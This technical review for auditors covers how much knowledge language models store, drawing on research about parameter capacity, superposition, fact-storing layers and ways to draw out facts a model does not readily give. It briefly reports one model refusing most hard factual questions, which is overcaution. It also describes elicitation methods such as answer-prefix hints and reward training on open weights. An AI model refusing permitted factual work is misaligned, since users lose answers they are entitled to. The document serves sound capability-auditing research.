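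For mixtures of experts, total parameters predicted accuracy better than the parameters active for each word ($R^2$ of 0.67 against 0.41). This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that idle experts hold facts too. But Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a reanalysis of the first version, consider the gap partly an artifact, because most of the active counts lie between 10 and 40 billion, which leaves a regression little variation to fit. In that version, estimates of a model's size were typically off by a factor of 1.69 using active parameters and 1.49 using total parameters, a much smaller difference than the one in $R^2$.

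Newer models showed no clear gain in knowledge over older ones of the same size. Among 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a fixed size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Sturb and LawrenceC tried hard to overturn the equivalent result in the first version, for instance by allowing for differences between developers and between model families, but it held in every test.

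The estimates of individual models' sizes are much less reliable. The 90% error band spans a factor of 3.2 in each direction, so an estimate of 1 trillion parameters means a range of about 300 billion to 3.2 trillion. The paper's first version put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion. Sturb and LawrenceC found that the code had rounded negative scores up to zero, contrary to the paper's description, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion. Bojie Li replied that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. His revised version gives 4.7 trillion, with an error band of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

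Refusals also lower the scores because they count as wrong answers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51%, compared with 73% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the tier 5 questions, while the older model refused 15%. We can't tell from the scores whether Sonnet 4 had lost the facts or was declining to give them, so an auditor should treat its score as a minimum.

### The densing law

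General ability per parameter seems to have grown very quickly over the same period. In Xiao, Cai and colleagues' *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), a model's capability density is the size of the reference model that would match its performance, divided by its own size:

$$\rho = \frac{\hat N}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the model's parameter count and $\hat N$ is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score. A 2-billion-parameter model that performs like a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. This differs from bits per parameter, although both are called density.

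Xiao and colleagues tested 29 open models on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, a 2.4-billion-parameter model released in February 2024 matched or beat a 7-billion-parameter model from September 2023. Tsinghua University's announcement of the published version, *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, based on 51 models released up to April 2025. At that rate, a model needs only about one-eleventh as many parameters to reach the same score a year later.

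If the same trend held for obscure facts, scores on Bojie Li's questions would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month at a fixed size, ten times the increase he found. Using the same method, he found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions that require reasoning, rose by about 2 points a month. Scores on SimpleQA, which tests short factual answers, rose by 0.03 points a month, though he had only ten models to compare.

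The densing law was never meant to cover the recall of obscure facts, as Sturb and LawrenceC point out, so Bojie Li goes too far in calling this a falsification of it. They also doubt the law itself, because Xiao and colleagues calibrated it with tiny models of their own, and developers may simply have used more and more computing power to train small models. The exact doubling time is therefore doubtful. But the reason small models have improved matters less to an auditor than the fact that they have improved without storing more obscure facts.

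### Looped models separate storage from use

Comparisons between released models can't fully separate facts from skills, since the models also differ in their training data. Experiments with looped models separate them better. A looped model runs the text through the same layers several times before predicting the next word, so it does more computation with the same number of weights.

In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1 million to 40 million parameters on invented biographies, showing them each biography 1,000 times. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter whether they used their layers once or four times.

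The same researchers then tested how well models could use what they had stored. The models had to work out a chain of additions, multiplications and similar operations modulo 23 and give the answer without writing out any steps. This requires few facts, but the model has to combine them in the right order. The table gives accuracy on the longest chains in each test.

| Layers stored | Times used | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
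|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 21.5% | 8.4% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 6 | 98.1% | 96.3% | 78.0% |
| 3 | 1 | 75.4% | 29.8% | 11.0% |
| 3 | 4 | 97.9% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
| 6 | 1 | 84.7% | 59.5% | 20.0% |
| 6 | 2 | 93.4% | 88.5% | 35.1% |
| 12 | 1 | 93.6% | 94.4% | 34.8% |

Looping a two-layer model raised its accuracy on 16 operations from 8% to 96% without adding any weights. On 24 operations, the looped model beat an ordinary 12-layer model. Looped models also needed fewer examples to learn to answer questions that chain facts together, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of A?"

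Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The 4th Dimension for Scaling Model Size*, found the same pattern with different tests. Repeating the layers left storage of random numbers nearly unchanged but raised a four-layer model's accuracy on invented word problems from 46% to 62%. Their evidence on storage is weaker because they measured how certain the model was of its predictions, not whether the predictions were right. They note that reasoning ability has no clear unit like the bit, so they used the percentage of problems solved.

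The effect also appears in larger models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues trained looped models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters that matched ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion on most benchmarks. Parameter count therefore limits how many facts a model can hold much more tightly than what it can do with them.

### How much room a body of facts needs

Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous body of facts comes to one million bits. That equals 125 kilobytes, or the personal details of about 21,000 of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people. At 2 bits per parameter, a model needs 500,000 parameters to hold these facts, which is 0.007% of a model with 7 billion parameters. If the model met each fact only about 100 times in training, the density falls to 1 bit per parameter and the share doubles to 0.014%.

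Junk in the training data raises the number of parameters needed, but not by enough to matter. Even with the twentyfold loss of capacity that Allen-Zhu and Li measured in their worst case, the million bits would need 20 million parameters, only 0.3% of the model.

A model with fewer than 500,000 parameters is therefore probably too small to store these facts. The minimum must be higher for a model that can hold a conversation, because it also needs room for English. But even the smallest model in Bojie Li's study has 135 million parameters, enough for 270 million bits. Size alone can't rule out a million bits of facts in any language model that people use.

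An auditor can use a model's size to rule out claims that it holds more knowledge than it has capacity for. A 7-billion-parameter model with a capacity of 14 billion bits can't hold 100 billion bits of technical literature, so much of that literature must be missing. But the auditor can't tell from this which parts are missing.

### Why rarity limits a model more than size

A model can have plenty of room for a set of facts and still fail to learn them. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text in varying proportions. They trained a model with 70 million parameters on 320,000 biographies. When biographies made up 25% of the text or less, the model recalled almost none of them. Above 30%, accuracy climbed steadily.

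Longer training didn't help when biographies made up 20% of the text. Gu and colleagues extended training until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times, and the model's recall was still close to zero. The model had ample room for the biographies, which come to about 16 million bits at roughly 50 bits per person, while its 70 million parameters could hold 140 million.

Their explanation is that the facts compete with everything else in the training data. Training reduces the average prediction error, so capacity tends to go wherever it reduces that error most. Storing one more bit about a fact that makes up a fraction $f$ of the text reduces the average error by about $f$. Using the same capacity for general patterns in web text also reduces the error, by an amount that shrinks as the model grows and the best patterns are used up. A fact is worth storing only if its frequency is above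 the point where the two gains are equal:

$$f_{\text{threshold}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

where $M$ is the model's capacity and $\alpha$ describes how quickly the error on web text falls as models grow. The measured value of $\alpha$, about 0.28, predicts an exponent of 1.28. Gu and colleagues found 1.15 when they tested this on biographies of varying frequency. At that rate, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer.

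This may also explain why longer training did help Allen-Zhu and Li's models recover from junk data. Their junk biographies were rarely repeated, so storing them didn't help the model. But web text is full of patterns worth learning, so a small model always has better uses for its capacity.

Real models show a similar threshold. Gu and colleagues tested three families of open-weight models on facts from Wikidata, a public database. They used views of the related Wikipedia pages as a rough measure of how common each fact is. In general, the larger the model, the less popular a subject could be before accuracy dropped below 60%.

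How well a model knows a fact depends on how often that specific fact appears in its training data. In Bojie Li's study, models gave the name of a prominent place or institution correctly 73% of the time, but its founding year only 47% of the time, because most pages that mention a famous bridge leave out the year it opened. For obscure places and institutions, the figures were 30% and 26%. Citation measures explained only about a third of the variation in which researchers the models recognized. The models recognized researchers with a popular software tool or their own Wikipedia page much better than their citations would suggest. An auditor therefore can't judge how rare a fact is from how obscure its subject seems, and needs to search the training data for the fact itself.

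The wording of a fact also affects how easily a model learns it. Gu and colleagues added very short summaries of real Wikipedia biographies to the training data, while keeping the total share of biographical text the same. When the summaries amounted to 30% of the original biographies' length, a model learned 20 times as many of the facts. A dangerous fact in a compact table or a set of study notes may therefore be easier to learn than its share of the text suggests.

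A fact's rarity in the training data suggests that a model hasn't stored it, but doesn't prove it. Gu and colleagues set their threshold for invented biographies at the point where accuracy drops below 80%, so a model can still hold many facts that are rarer than the threshold. The theory also assumes ideal training, and real training sometimes stores things that ideal training would probably leave out, such as the Japanese passage reproduced by a model that Morris and colleagues trained. Tan and colleagues' adapters also stored rare secrets, perhaps because the frozen model beneath them already handled ordinary English, so they had little else to learn.

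The protection also weakens as models grow. If the measured exponent held from 7 billion to 700 billion parameters, the larger model would learn facts about 200 times rarer than the smaller one could. An auditor who finds that a small model lacks a rare fact can therefore infer very little about whether a larger model trained on the same data lacks it too.

### If the danger lies in skill

This way of estimating room works only for facts. If an attacker mainly lacks skill, such as planning an experiment or finding out why one failed, there is no known minimum number of bits to compare with the model's size. An auditor therefore can't clear a small model by its parameter count. Test results also go out of date quickly as evidence about small models in general, because if the densing law is even roughly right, a model released a year later may have the same ability at a fraction of the size.

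Rarity offers some protection here too. Gu and colleagues found the same kind of threshold when they trained models to calculate the slope between two points. Models that were too small, or that had too few examples in their training data, almost never got the answer right. But this is a narrow skill, and the researchers controlled every example of it. General troubleshooting comes up in car repair manuals, programming forums and chemistry courses, so a developer can't easily count how many examples of it are in a model's training data.

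A skilled model also doesn't need all the facts in its weights, because a user can paste a technical paper into the conversation or connect the model to a search engine. A model with the facts but little skill is more like a reference book, and may be no more useful to an attacker than a library. An auditor worried about skill should therefore give the model the relevant documents, set it problems it can't have seen before, and measure how far it gets.

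## Superposition: how a network holds more features than it has dimensions

Premises 2 to 4 of the pessimistic argument are about how a model arranges what it stores, which an auditor can't work out just from knowing how much it can store. According to premise 2, networks store so much by overlap, with each weight helping to store many facts. The evidence for this comes mostly from research on superposition, which began with the slightly different question of how a network can keep track of so many properties of its input using so few numbers.

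### Features as directions

At each layer, a transformer turns every word of its input into a list of numbers called activations. The length of this list is the layer's width, or number of dimensions. A small language model might have a width of 1,024, so we can picture each word's activations as an arrow in a 1,024-dimensional space.

A feature is a property of the input, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. Many features seem to correspond to directions in this space. The more strongly a feature is present, the further the activations extend in its direction. When several features are present, their contributions add up:

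$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_m w_m$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and $w_i$ is its direction, an arrow of length 1. To read feature $i$ back, the next layer can take the dot product of $h$ and $w_i$, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results:

$$h \cdot w_i = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j\,(w_j \cdot w_i)$$

The first term is the correct answer. The rest is interference from other features whose directions overlap with $w_i$. If all the directions are at right angles, the overlaps are zero and the reading is exact, but a space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ such directions. If a network represents more than $n$ features, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition.

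### What the toy models showed

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. The reconstruction step ends with a ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Some features were more important than others, meaning that training penalized errors on them more heavily. The researchers also varied sparsity, the share of inputs in which a feature is absent.

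When the features were nearly always present, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, works through a case with two features and one dimension that shows why sparsity matters. The first feature pushes the single number up by 1 and the second pushes it down by 1, so a positive number means the first is present and a negative number means the second is. The reading fails only when both are present, because they cancel out. If each feature appears independently with probability $p$, the total expected error is $2p^2$. A network that stores one feature perfectly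 and always treats the other as absent has an expected error of $p$. When each feature appears in 1% of inputs, sharing the dimension makes the error 50 times smaller.

This trick needs the ReLU. A readout that only multiplies and adds captures at most half of each feature's variation, however rare the features are. A simple test on activations can therefore miss a feature that the network represents well.

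No readout can decode certain combinations of features. If three features are spaced evenly around a circle, the network can recover any one of them exactly when it occurs on its own, but when all three are equally present they sum to zero, which is the same result as when none is present. Superposition works because most combinations of features rarely occur.

Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from models this small. A common piece of evidence for superposition in larger networks is that many neurons (the individual numbers in a layer) respond to several unrelated things. But Shi and colleagues point out that this can happen even when the features' directions don't overlap. Rotating two feature directions that are at right angles makes both neurons respond to both features, while the directions stay at right angles. Random starting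 weights can also leave several features on one neuron even when the layer has enough neurons to give each its own.

### How many directions fit

In high dimensions, even random directions overlap very little. In a layer 1,024 wide, two random directions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{1024}$, or 1/32, and the overlap is as likely to be negative as positive.

Suppose 20 features are active, each with strength 1, and the next layer checks for another feature that is absent. The reading should be 0, but it is the sum of 20 small overlaps, which partly cancel and leave a typical error of $\sqrt{20}/32$, or about 0.14. A cutoff halfway between 0 and 1 will nearly always give the right answer, but among a million absent features, about 170 would exceed it by chance. With 100 features active, the typical error rises to 0.31 and more than 50,000 would exceed it. The error in each reading depends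 on how many features are active at once, and hardly at all on how many the layer can represent.

The number of nearly right-angled directions grows exponentially with width. The chance that two random directions in $n$ dimensions overlap by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}$. Among $N$ directions there are about $N^2/2$ pairs, so the expected number of pairs over the limit is at most $N^2 e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}$. As long as this is below 1, some set of $N$ directions must have no such pairs. That holds for any $N$ up to

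$$N = e^{n\varepsilon^2/4}$$

With a limit of 0.25, a layer of width 1,024 has room for about 9 million directions. Doubling the width squares that number, to about 79 trillion. A stricter limit requires a wider layer to fit as many directions. With a limit of 0.1, the same argument guarantees only 13 directions at a width of 1,024, even though 1,024 directions fit at right angles.

Small overlaps between pairs also don't guarantee that every combination of features can be read correctly. If 20 overlaps of 1/32 all had the same sign, they would add up to 0.63 and cross the cutoff. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng proved how wide a layer must be to rule out such failures in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026). If at most $k$ of $m$ features are active at once, and each readout only multiplies and adds, the width has to grow roughly as $k^2 \log m$. The logarithm still allows an exponential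 number of features, but doubling the number active at once takes about four times the width. A slower method that searches for the smallest set of features that would explain the activations needs a width of only about $k \log(m/k)$.

### Representing features and computing with them

So far we have taken the features as given, but a real network has to compute which ones are present, using rules stored in its weights. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) showed that computing features requires a far larger network than representing them.

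"On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition" studies networks that combine yes-or-no features in pairs. An output might be "the text is about France and asks for a capital", which is true only if both parts are. If few outputs are active at once, a network can represent $m$ of them with as few as about $\log m$ neurons. Computing them takes at least on the order of $\sqrt{m \log m}$ neurons and $m \log m$ parameters. Ignoring constant factors, a million outputs would take about 20 neurons to represent, and about 4,500 neurons and 20 million parameters to compute.

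The proof uses the same kind of counting as the limit on stored facts. The same network design, with different weights, must be able to compute any list of $m$ pairs in any order. There are at least $m!$ such lists, so the weights need at least $\log_2(m!)$ bits to specify one, or roughly $m \log_2 m$. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, the number of parameters must grow at least as fast as $m \log m$. A layer connecting $n$ neurons to $n$ others has $n^2$ weights, so $n$ must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{m \log m}$.

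Adler and Shavit also designed a network that comes close to this limit. In its simplest form, each output gets its own random set of neurons:

1. Each of the output's two inputs, when present, adds 1 to every neuron in the set.
2. Every neuron subtracts 1, so the total is positive only if both inputs are present, and a ReLU turns anything negative into zero.
3. The next step averages over the set to get the answer. The sets overlap, which adds some noise, but rounding small values to zero removes it before the next layer.

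The main version allows only two active inputs at a time, and the resources it needs grow exponentially as that number increases. The lower bound is also limited, because it applies to a design that must handle any list of pairs. Shi and colleagues stress that one specialized function may need far fewer parameters.

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) studied a network that computes every possible pair of its inputs, so the weights don't need to specify which pairs to compute. If each input has its own dimension, the number of neurons needs to grow only as a power of the logarithm of the number of inputs. They also proved that a wide enough layer of random weights makes every pair readable with small error. These results describe growth rates and aren't practical designs. One version uses the eighth power of the logarithm, which Shi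 and colleagues calculate is about 25 billion for a million inputs.

Neither group proved that ordinary training finds such solutions. Shi and colleagues review three experiments that trained networks with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. In the first, the network had a lower error than one that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, which suggested that the features were sharing neurons. The second experiment showed that this advantage came from an accidental mixing of the features in the target outputs and disappeared without it.

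In the third, training with the usual squared error again produced a network that handled half the features and dropped the others. Raising the errors to the fourth power instead, which penalizes large errors much more heavily, produced a network that shared neurons among features. Each feature used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. So training can find shared computation, but this depends on the task and on how the researchers score errors.

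### What this means for premise 2

Superposition lets a layer represent exponentially many features, but it doesn't let the weights store more knowledge than their precision allows. In Adler and Shavit's setting, each learned combination takes about $\log m$ bits, and the network needs enough parameters to hold those bits.

Dense storage requires overlap in some parts of a network but not in others. An MLP layer that reads and writes activations 1,024 wide can't be dense unless many facts share each neuron. Each neuron has 1,024 incoming weights and 1,024 outgoing ones, so a neuron reserved for one invented person's employer would use 2,048 weights to store 8 bits. To reach 2 bits per weight, it would have to store about 500 such facts.

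An embedding table can be dense without this kind of sharing. In Basareh and colleagues' largest model, the table had far more entities than dimensions, so its rows overlapped as directions, but each weight belonged to a single entity. So premise 2 is probably right about MLP layers, but density alone doesn't show that a weight serves many facts.

### Whether real language models are in superposition

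Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, looked for superposition in released models. They distinguish weak superposition, in which a network represents only the most common features, without interference, from strong superposition, in which it represents all features with some overlap. In their toy networks, strong superposition made the error fall in proportion to 1/width for a wide range of feature frequencies. Under weak superposition, the rate depended heavily on how common the features were.

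Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open-weight models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and measured the overlaps between the tokens' directions in the output head, the final table that turns activations into predictions. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/width. The models' prediction error, excluding the part that doesn't depend on size, fell as 1/width^0.91, close to the predicted 1/width. They conclude that language models are in strong superposition.

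This conclusion is hard to dispute for the output head, whose table has more than 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions, so many directions must overlap. But the head is only one part of the network, and tokens are a poor stand-in for concepts such as "mentions a dog". Shi and colleagues add that a matching exponent doesn't show that overlap causes the fall in error throughout the network.

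Evidence from the inner layers is less direct. Adler and Shavit cite a study that extracted about 12 million features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The study's researchers thought the full number was still orders of magnitude higher. This suggests that the model has many more features than dimensions, though Shi and colleagues warn that the extraction tools can split one feature into several.

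Random directions would also have squared overlaps of about 1/width. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) compared the average interference in sets of directions with the lowest mathematically possible for their number and width. Random directions came within 0.05% of this minimum. All 40 published sets of directions they measured from trained models had more interference than random ones, between 0.6% and 20% above the minimum. When they applied the same extraction tool to a model with random weights, the excess nearly vanished. They conclude that the extra interference comes from what the models have learned.

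Features probably overlap partly because related ones point in similar directions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows in small networks that when features tend to occur together, overlap can strengthen the correct signal instead of adding noise, and the features form clusters by meaning. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) reports overlaps that reflect meaning in language models too, among a small set of features checked against human ratings. This kind of overlap matters more to an auditor than the random kind because it could link the features for dangerous topics to those for related harmless ones.

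### Layers built to store facts

Researchers have also built fact-storing layers by calculating the weights directly. This lets them follow exactly how dense storage creates interference.

The simplest design is the old Hebbian memory. Each fact links a key, such as the direction for France, to a value, such as the direction for Paris. The designer multiplies each fact's two directions into a table of numbers, then adds all the tables together, so every weight in the final table contains a contribution from every fact. When the layer receives the key for France, it returns the direction for Paris plus a little of every other stored value, in proportion to how much that value's key overlaps with France's. The answer is correct if the output matches Paris better than any other value.

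Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, improved on this with an MLP layer that responds to approximately the square of the overlap between keys. Squaring turns a typical overlap of 1/32 into about 1/1,000, which leaves room for many more facts. For keys and values spread evenly in all directions, they proved that the margin, the gap between the score of the right answer and that of its closest rival, is at least

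$$1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F \log F}{P}}$$

where $F$ is the number of facts, $P$ is the number of parameters and $C$ is a constant. The layer works as long as the margin is positive, so it needs about $F \log F$ parameters. The counting limit grows at the same rate, so no design can improve on this by more than a constant factor, if each parameter holds a fixed number of bits. (At limited precision, their construction needs an extra logarithmic factor in total bits.)

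A fact with $F$ possible answers carries $\log_2 F$ bits, so the fraction under the square root in the formula is proportional to the number of bits per parameter. Storing four times as many bits in the same layer therefore doubles the bound on interference.

Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, had earlier reached the best possible growth rate for some sets of values with a different design. One part of the layer turns each key into a short code, and a second part expands the code into the answer. This design needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than the best earlier construction. Even Garcia and colleagues' most efficient version, however, needed 6 to 10 times as many parameters as a trained layer storing the same facts.

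Both groups found that a layer can store facts that the rest of the network has trouble using. In a transformer, the attention layer supplies the key, always with some error. If the layer storing the facts is so full that its margins are close to zero, a slightly wrong key retrieves the wrong fact. A layer therefore has to hold somewhat less than its maximum to be useful.

Garcia and colleagues also edited facts by replacing a whole layer. In their main test, they trained a one-layer transformer to recall who wrote which books through a fixed fact-storing layer, then replaced that layer with another containing a revised list. Both layers got their weights from ordinary training, not from direct calculation. With 10% of the facts changed, the swap scored 0.999 on a measure that covers the new facts, the unchanged ones and reworded questions, while the best method that adjusted the existing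 weights scored 0.550. The swap raised perplexity on the rest of the text by only 2%. In a separate test, layers with calculated weights scored above 0.98. The facts inside a layer were probably well mixed with one another but almost completely separate from the model's other abilities. This was a small network designed for the purpose, and the design covers only one layer, so the result doesn't show that anyone could do the same with a commercial model.

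### Three meanings of density

Discussions of "dense" networks often run together three different quantities. (Shi and colleagues find seven meanings of "capacity" in the superposition literature alone.)

| Quantity | What it measures | Where researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per parameter | Information stored for each weight | The model's answers to questions with known information content |
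| Features per dimension | Readable features for each unit of width | Activations |
| Entanglement | How far two domains of knowledge share representations, pathways or weights | A comparison of the two domains inside the model |

The number of readable features, the capacity to store facts, and the degree of entanglement can vary separately. In Hänni and colleagues' random layer, the number of readable features can be far larger than the number of neurons, although the layer is untrained and stores no facts. The replaceable layers in Garcia and colleagues' editing tests are of a kind that can store facts at the best possible growth rate, yet their facts were barely entangled with the rest of the network. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) varied the entanglement between biology and other subjects across six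 models of the same size trained on the same data.

Some links between the three have been proved. If a network has more features than dimensions, at least some of the features' directions must overlap. In the layers Garcia and colleagues study, the bound on interference between stored facts rises with the number of bits per parameter. Other links rest on measurements, such as the overlaps Liu and colleagues found in output heads and the extra overlap Borobia and colleagues traced to learning.

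The claim that overlap between features entangles particular domains is mostly an assumption. Random overlap causes a little interference between every pair of features, so it connects virology no more closely to vaccine research than to car repair. A closer connection has to come from learned overlap, which depends on which topics appear together in the training data and could arise even in a model with plenty of spare capacity.

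The claim that changing one feature damages overlapping features is also an assumption. *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026), a study of how networks lose old abilities as they learn new ones, says only that strengthening one direction may disturb another. The size of any damage would depend on how the feature is changed and whether the network uses the overlapping part.

The pessimistic argument depends most on its least supported claim, that storing more bits per parameter increases entanglement. None of these studies measured both quantities in the same language models. A direct test would train models of the same size on increasing numbers of facts and check whether two fixed topics share more structure in the models trained on more facts.

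## Finding knowledge by asking questions

The simplest way to look for knowledge in a model is to ask for it. According to Premise 3 of the pessimistic argument, a fact can go unnoticed because no question draws it out. Experiments with harmless facts show that this happens even in very capable models, and they give some idea of how often.

### Encoded facts and known facts

To measure what questions miss, researchers need a second way to tell whether a model holds a fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) test whether the model can complete the text it probably learned the fact from. They cut off short Wikipedia passages just before a key name, date or place. One passage describes the Scottish band Love and Money and lists its founders, but stops before naming the bassist. If the model continues with "Bobby Paterson", it has probably stored the fact,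 because his name appears nowhere in the prompt.

Each fact comes with ten questions. Two test encoding by having the model either complete the passage or answer a question placed at the end of it. Four test recall without the passage. Two of these ask who the bassist was (the direct form), and two ask which band Paterson helped to form (the reverse form). The last four are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions.

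The model answers each question eight times. The question's grade, $g(q)$, is the share of correct answers among those that are clearly right or wrong. If $E_f$ is the set of two encoding tests for a fact $f$, and $Q_f$ is the set of four recall questions, then

$$\text{encoded: } \exists\, q \in E_f \text{ with } g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\quad \text{known: } g(q) > 0.5 \;\; \forall\, q \in Q_f$$

A model encodes a fact if it states the fact more than half the time in either of the tests that include the passage. It knows the fact if it answers each of the four recall questions correctly more than half the time. Calderon and colleagues test encoding with extended reasoning switched off, so that the model can't work out the answer step by step. They test knowledge both with and without extended reasoning.

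### How many stored facts the questions miss

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts and graded more than four million answers. The table shows six of the models. The last column gives the share of facts that a model had encoded among those it did not know without reasoning. This share follows from their breakdown of the failures.

| Model | Encoded | Known without reasoning | Known with or without reasoning | Unknown without reasoning, but encoded |
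|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 14% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9% | 10.5% | 14.6% | 36% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8% | 23.8% | 32.1% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% | 63% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% | 93% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded nearly all the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall 26% to 34% of them. In models trained to reason, extended reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall without it, and fewer than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. This suggests that reasoning mostly helps a model retrieve facts it has encoded, and only occasionally lets it work out or guess new ones.

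The gap between encoding and knowledge exists partly because encoding is defined as requiring one success and knowledge as requiring four. An attacker also needs only one success. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, so a questionnaire using only direct questions would miss about one encoded fact in six. Under the stricter definition, it would miss about one in three.

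The encoding tests can also be wrong. A capable model may sometimes guess correctly because the passage narrows down the possible answers. Calderon and colleagues discarded facts that looked easy to guess, and the smallest model completed only 14% of the rest, so the passages rarely reveal the answer. A model may also encode a fact that neither test detects.

Calderon and colleagues conclude from the four Gemma models that larger models store more facts but don't necessarily get better at retrieving them. Their figures suggest that retrieval does improve with size. The 1-billion-parameter model recalled about 6% of the facts it had encoded, and the 27-billion-parameter model recalled 47%. The larger model has more recall failures mainly because it has more facts to recall.

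### Rare facts and reversed questions

Rarity affects recall much more than encoding, at least on Wikipedia. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts in the first group and 63.3% in the second. Reasoning raised recall by 20 percentage points for the rare facts and 11 for the popular ones.

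The direction of a question also affects whether a model answers it correctly. GPT-5 passed the reverse questions for 74% of the facts it had encoded, 9 points below its score on the direct questions. But in the multiple-choice versions, nine of the 13 models did better on the reverse questions, and the other four did about equally well on both. A multiple-choice test can therefore reveal knowledge that an open question misses, although it also lets the model guess.

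Calderon and colleagues compared overall success rates on formal and conversational versions of the questions in 104 tests and found no significant difference. Wording might still affect whether a model recalls a particular fact, but an auditor with limited time would probably learn more by reversing a question or adding context than by paraphrasing it.

Recall seems to depend on how closely the question resembles the text the model learned from. Allen-Zhu and Li's biography results fit this explanation, since fixed wording in the training text ruined recall but barely changed density. None of the results in this section point to overlap in the weights, which is how Premise 3 explains hidden facts.

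### Drawing out more

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated why reasoning helps models recall simple facts, which involve no steps to work through. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a set of hard factual questions still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%, so the extra computation alone helps. The content of the reasoning also helps, because the model recovered most of the benefit with reasoning switched off when it was given a list of related facts from the original reasoning, with any statement of the answer removed.

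*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compares four reasoning models with and without an instruction to think step by step, and concludes that by default they don't reason in the way that best helps recall. An auditor who tests a model only on its default settings will therefore tend to underestimate its knowledge.

An auditor who already knows the answer can also give the model the first part of it. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer to questions the models had got wrong. For answers at least two tokens long, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. A random first token lowered accuracy.

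The first token is a large hint, however. If it narrows 200 possible cities to two, it supplies 6.6 of the answer's 7.6 bits. Sok and colleagues accept that a corrected error doesn't prove the model had encoded the fact, but they offer two other pieces of evidence that it often had. The models solved most of these questions by reasoning without the hint, and they continued a correct beginning more confidently than an equally likely wrong one.

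Training can draw out still more knowledge. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for correct answers to factual questions, then tested them on entirely different facts. Accuracy rose by an average of about 27% in relative terms, and on one set of questions Llama 3.1 8B went from 30% to 46%. The trained models also answered 6% to 13% of the questions that the originals had got wrong in all 128 attempts. The training can't have taught them these facts, though it may have made them better at guessing. Anyone with the weights can do the same, so an open-weight model's score before such training is a poor guide to what users could extract.

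### Right answers that the model never gives

Asking a model the same question many times doesn't establish whether it knows the answer either. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for "hidden knowledge", defined as the difference between how well a model's internal signals rank possible answers and how well its outputs do. They paired correct answers with wrong ones and scored each method by the share of pairs in which it ranked the correct answer higher.

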